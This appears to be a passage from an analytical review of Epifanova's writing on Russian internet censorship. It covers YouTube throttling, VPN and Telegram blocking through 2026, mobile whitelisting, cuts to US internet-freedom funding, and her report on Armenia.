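Epifanova and Weber say that China and Russia did not yet have a real alliance. Their examples support this, since nearly all show the two governments acting separately or copying each other. The examples give little support to the stronger warning in Epifanova's sanctions paper that the two countries would probably join forces in cyberattacks and economic espionage.

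In 2024 Epifanova returned to the subject of state control inside Russia with a German-language article in *OSTEUROPA*, for which she had once done freelance research. *Block, Monitor, Punish* (Epifanova, 2024) reports that the state was now blocking websites and social media on a large scale and that people could be prosecuted for remarks in private emails or chats. She also reported that the state was working on a "super app" on the Chinese model for private messages, banking and dealings with the authorities. By 2026 the state was promoting a domestic messenger, Max, in place of Telegram, but Zavadskaya found that adoption was still uneven.

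## Work on internet blocking, internet freedom funding and Armenia, 2025 and 2026

The Russian state blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in early 2022, but not YouTube. Just before the invasion, Epifanova and Dietrich had doubted that Roskomnadzor would risk even slowing YouTube, but the agency did so in July 2024. Epifanova (2025) explained how it slowed the site in *Throttling of YouTube Shows That Russia Is Getting Better at Online Censorship*. The article appeared on February 12, 2025 in Carnegie Politika, the Carnegie Endowment's publication on Russia and its neighbors, which later included it in its "Best of 2025" collection.

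### How Russia slowed YouTube

YouTube had more than 90 million monthly users in Russia and was a key source of uncensored information. Its popularity and its ties to other Google services gave it some protection. Epifanova wrote that blocking it could disrupt maps, cloud storage and above all Android phones, so Roskomnadzor throttled it instead.

The agency did this by making it hard to reach Google Global Cache, the servers Google had installed inside the networks of Russian providers such as Rostelecom, MTS and Megafon. These servers store copies of videos close to viewers, so a popular video does not have to cross the border again for each person who watches it. People then turned on VPNs and loaded the same videos from YouTube's servers abroad. Epifanova argued that this was why total traffic rose.

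By her figures, YouTube's traffic nearly halved after the first slowdown and halved again in December 2024. In January 2025 it made up 6 to 12 percent of Russian internet traffic, down from 43 percent before the throttling. Traffic through MSK-IX, Moscow's largest internet exchange point, began to rise in late July and early August 2024. Total web traffic in Russia almost tripled over the year.

Epifanova wrote that this growth "clearly points" to VPN use. The timing at MSK-IX fits, but the figures do not prove it. Video served from a cache inside a provider's own network never passes through an exchange point, so traffic at the exchange would have risen wherever viewers went, including to Russian video sites. The tripling is also too large to come from YouTube alone. If YouTube was 43 percent of all traffic and every viewer had moved to a VPN, total traffic would have stayed about the same.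 Either the total leaves out traffic from the caches, or something else was also growing.

The fall in YouTube's share from 43 percent overstates how many people stopped watching, because people who watch through a VPN no longer count toward YouTube's traffic.

Other sources provide better evidence of VPN use. Epifanova reported that Russians downloaded VPN apps more than 33 million times in 2022, nearly three times as often as in 2021. CEPA, a US think tank, cites an estimate of up to 66 million VPN users in April 2026, more than 45 percent of the population. An independent analyst derived that number from search queries, and three pollsters produced slightly lower estimates.

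Russian officials blamed Google for the slowdown, saying it had stopped maintaining its caching servers. Aging equipment could explain a gradual decline, but it is a poor explanation for two sharp drops five months apart. It also doesn't explain why people needed a VPN, since Google normally sends a request to another server when a cache fails. In July 2024 Alexander Khinshtein, then head of the information policy committee in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, announced the slowdown himself and presented it as a way to put pressure on YouTube. Epifanova was right about the cause, even if she inferred too much from the traffic.

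### From doubts to "digital borders"

In 2020, Epifanova had doubted that Russia could fully carry out the sovereign internet law. She now wrote that Roskomnadzor had needed "just five years to erect digital borders around the country". She did not think its control was total and noted that technical outages of the whole RuNet were becoming more common. But people without technical skills could no longer easily reach uncensored news.

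Besides YouTube, her main evidence was the campaign against VPNs. Roskomnadzor had blocked about 200 VPN services by early 2025. It had also started to block widely used VPN protocols such as OpenVPN, IKEv2 and WireGuard, which are the rules a device and a VPN server follow to exchange data. Epifanova considered this the more dangerous method. A user whose VPN service is blocked can switch to another, but that doesn't help if the new service uses a blocked protocol.

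Roskomnadzor could not yet target every protocol, and Epifanova saw this as a small remaining "window of internet freedom". The agency planned to spend almost 60 billion rubles (about $600 million) on better VPN blocking. Since March 2024, it had also blocked web pages that explained how to get around censorship. Apple had removed more than 100 VPN services from its Russian app store since July 2024. The campaign continued after her article, and by mid-January 2026 the agency had restricted more than 400 VPNs, according to The Moscow Times.

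Epifanova ended the article by returning to her 2020 forecast of a "splinternet". She wrote that democracies were now putting up digital borders too, and that the US plan to block TikTok would give other governments an excuse to do the same. She may be right about the excuse, but the plan can't be much more than an excuse for Russia, because its sovereign internet law came before the American moves against TikTok.

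### The second attempt to block Telegram

Telegram had become a refuge for independent media and bloggers, though pro-Kremlin channels used it just as freely. In a forecast that was soon tested, Epifanova also wrote in the article that Roskomnadzor would "probably succeed" if the state decided to block Telegram, because it had learned from its failure in 2018 and was much better equipped.

In August 2025, the Russian authorities started throttling encrypted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, officially to fight fraud, according to Mediazona's *No country for Telegram* (2026). Roskomnadzor announced tighter restrictions on Telegram in early February 2026, and Russian media reported that a full block would follow by April 1.

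The most detailed measurements come from OONI, a research project whose volunteers run an app that tests whether websites and services are reachable. Xynou (2026), in *Russia blocked Telegram*, analyzed OONI tests on 547 Russian networks. Signs of blocking increased around March 15, jumped on March 20 and stayed high. Many connections timed out or broke off. Some of the strongest signs were on the networks of Rostelecom, VimpelCom and MTS, three of Russia's largest operators. Xynou cautioned that OONI had more tests from some networks than from others and that the block was not visible on every network.

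On March 20, 72 percent of the tests showed anomalies. Meduza's *Telegram blocking rate in Russia reaches 95%* (2026) reported 95 percent on April 10, the highest figure so far. OSW, a Warsaw think tank that studies Eastern Europe, put Telegram's availability without a VPN at 5 percent in early April in *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026). That number may well come from the same tests, so it should not count as separate confirmation. Still, Roskomnadzor had ended most direct access to Telegram in about a month, so Epifanova's forecast was correct on the technical question.

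Whether the block worked on users is less clear. According to OSW, Telegram still had over 94 million users in Russia in the first quarter of 2026, only about 1.5 percent fewer than in the previous quarter. Most of that quarter came before the block tightened, so the figure is weak evidence of its effect. Meduza's *49% of Russians still read Telegram channels despite blocking, Levada poll finds* (2026) is more useful, because by early April the app had not worked for most people without a VPN for several weeks. However, the share of Russians who relied mainly on Telegram channels for news had fallen over the year to 25 percent.

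Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder, gave a much higher figure in early April, which Meduza reported in *Telegram founder says 65 million Russians use app daily via VPN* (2026). His figure is hard to believe because, even by the highest estimate of the number of VPN users in Russia, it would mean that practically all of them opened Telegram every day.

The Telegram block hurt the state's supporters more than its critics. In the second half of March, pro-regime channels lost about 40 percent of their views, while opposition channels lost 17 percent, according to Novaya Gazeta figures cited by OSW. Opposition readers were more likely to have a VPN already. Russian soldiers at the front also lost a useful way to communicate. In June, TV Rain, an independent television network, said that more than 10 million people in Russia still watched or read it with both YouTube and Telegram blocked. TV Rain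 was one of five popular channels interviewed for Meduza's *Russia has been blocking Telegram for months* (2026).

Iran also banned Telegram, and Re: Russia argues that the ban failed because so many Iranians used VPNs to get around it. CEPA finds that a platform keeps fewer users the longer it is blocked, so the outcome in Russia may differ. Epifanova did not say what she would count as success. If she meant stopping people from using Telegram, Roskomnadzor had not done so by mid-2026.

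She had expected pro-Kremlin voices to move to VK, RuTube and other controlled sites. Max, the state's replacement app for private messages, had 77.5 million monthly users in February, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day* (2026), but some Russians reported being unable to log in to Gosuslugi, the state services portal, without it. By April, officials counted more than 107 million registrations. OSW says people limit what they do on Max because of its surveillance features. A small number went instead to foreign messengers such as China's WeChat and Turkey's BiP, the largest of these, which had 1.68 million Russian users in March.

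### Beyond blocking single services

Russians relied on VPNs to reach Telegram and YouTube, so the government tried to make VPNs inconvenient. In mid-April more than 20 Russian sites, including Gosuslugi, Sberbank, Yandex and the online shops Ozon and Wildberries, began blocking visitors who were using a VPN. The digital ministry also told mobile operators to charge heavy VPN users more, but The Moscow Times reported in May that the plan had stalled (*Russia Postpones Planned Surcharges on Mobile VPN Traffic Until Later This Year*, 2026). A source told the Russian outlet RBC that a working payment system would take three to four months to build, and parliamentary elections were due in September.

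Mobile internet shutdowns are a more drastic measure. In February 2026 the State Duma approved a bill that lets the FSB demand that operators cut off mobile communications. Mediazona's *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026) notes that lawmakers changed "requests" to "demands" between readings and removed the requirement of a security threat. In March, central Moscow had no mobile internet for nearly three weeks.

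During such restrictions the authorities often leave a "whitelist" of approved services running. Aris reports in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (2026) that this began as a defense against drones and is now routine. In July only 30.5 percent of mobile sessions in the Central Federal District, the region around Moscow, ran without restrictions. Border regions were almost entirely cut off.

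Epifanova's 2025 article described a system that blocks forbidden services and lets everything else through. A whitelist blocks everything except approved services, so an ordinary VPN cannot reach its server. Whitelisting comes closer to the "kill switch" she warned of in 2020, although it affects mobile networks and varies by region. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025) still called a fully effective information blackout unlikely.

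The government also plans to remove an obstacle that Epifanova stressed in 2020, the large number of providers. Stricter and more expensive licenses would push small and medium-sized companies out of the fixed broadband market, of which they hold about 30 percent. According to OSW, this would leave five companies under full state control. Remote areas and places near the front could lose service because the large companies consider them unprofitable.

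Epifanova had also thought that economic damage and public anger would hold the state back, but it went ahead despite both. In a survey by Russia's main business association, 85 percent of companies called the effects of the restrictions "critical" or "significant". Support for Putin's policies fell from 75.1 percent in January 2026 to 67.8 percent in early April, according to the state pollster VCIOM. OSW expects Putin to continue, because he puts the regime's security ahead of the economy. The delayed VPN surcharge suggests that public opinion can still affect the timing of restrictions.

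### US money for internet freedom

The US government was the largest funder of people who build anti-censorship tools. A month after her YouTube article, Epifanova (2025) asked what would happen if this funding stopped. DGAP published her memo, *Trump’s Reshuffling of US Foreign Aid Endangers Internet Freedom*, in English on March 13, 2025.

President Donald Trump had suspended all US foreign aid for 90 days on January 20. By March 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced the cancellation of 83 percent (about 5,200 contracts) of the programs at USAID, the US development agency. The State Department was to take over the remaining 1,000 or so.

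Epifanova described several sources of money for internet freedom. USAID and the State Department's human rights bureau paid for secure technology, digital security training, research on threats and campaigns against repressive internet laws. These and similar programs had most recently received around $270 million. Separately, the US Agency for Global Media, which oversees the government's international broadcasters, financed the Open Technology Fund. Congress had tripled that fund's budget since 2019, to more than $43 million. The fund supported the messenger Signal and Psiphon, a program for bypassing internet blocks.

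Epifanova cites the fund as saying that more than two billion people a day use technology it has supported. This figure probably includes everyone on WhatsApp, which uses Signal's encryption, so it is a poor measure of how many people rely on the fund to get past censorship.

US courts had already limited the freeze. On March 5 the Supreme Court upheld an order to pay about $2 billion for work that aid organizations had done. The National Endowment for Democracy, which supports civil society abroad with money from Congress, sued the same day and regained access to part of its funds five days later. But Epifanova pointed out that no judge could bring back the canceled contracts. Few organizations could survive 90 days without the money, and those that stayed in the programs faced new conditions. In a questionnaire, the State Department asked them whether they rejected diversity policies and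 "gender ideology", and what they contributed to US supplies of rare-earth minerals.

She expected US digital policy to follow the interests of large technology companies from then on, and she thought China and Russia would gain influence as a result. The memo gives little evidence for the second claim. The Russian state had planned and paid for its own controls before the aid cuts, so the controls did not depend on them. The cuts matter more for the people who develop and maintain VPNs and similar tools for getting around such controls.

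Her advice was more specific than in 2020. She wanted Germany's foreign office and development ministry to set up a joint internet freedom program on the American model. She also proposed a European foundation like the Open Technology Fund, which would pay for open-source software, especially decentralized social platforms and encrypted messengers. To fill the larger funding gap, she said the European Commission should discuss a joint fund with private foundations, philanthropists and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development.

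In the German version of the memo, which DGAP (2025) published the same month, she instead asked the German government to create the foundation itself. It seems to be the earlier version, because it does not mention the March court cases and says there was still no public information on what would happen to the State Department's human rights bureau. It lists her as a research fellow in the same DGAP center as in 2023.

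Neither version says how much money Europe should provide. This is a weakness, since Epifanova wrote that no single European country could replace the American funding, and a $40 million fund would be a very different proposal from a $300 million one.

The American funding came under more pressure on March 14, the day after the English memo appeared, when Trump ordered the Agency for Global Media to cut back to the minimum the law requires. The Open Technology Fund sued that month to keep its grant. It is not clear how much of the $270 million survived, or whether the Commission or any European government has taken up her proposal.

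### The report on Armenia

Epifanova's most recent publication, *Armenia: Digital Transformation and Governance Gaps*, probably came out in September 2026. DGAP lists it without a date, among articles on the state election in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania on September 20 and the Bosnian election on October 4.

Armenia wants to become a technology hub connecting the South Caucasus with Europe and Asia, and its government has made digital transformation central to its national development strategy. The title indicates that Epifanova sees shortcomings in how the country governs this change. The subtitle, *Challenges for German Foreign and Development Policy*, names two policy fields, and she had asked the ministries responsible for them in 2025 to work together on internet freedom.
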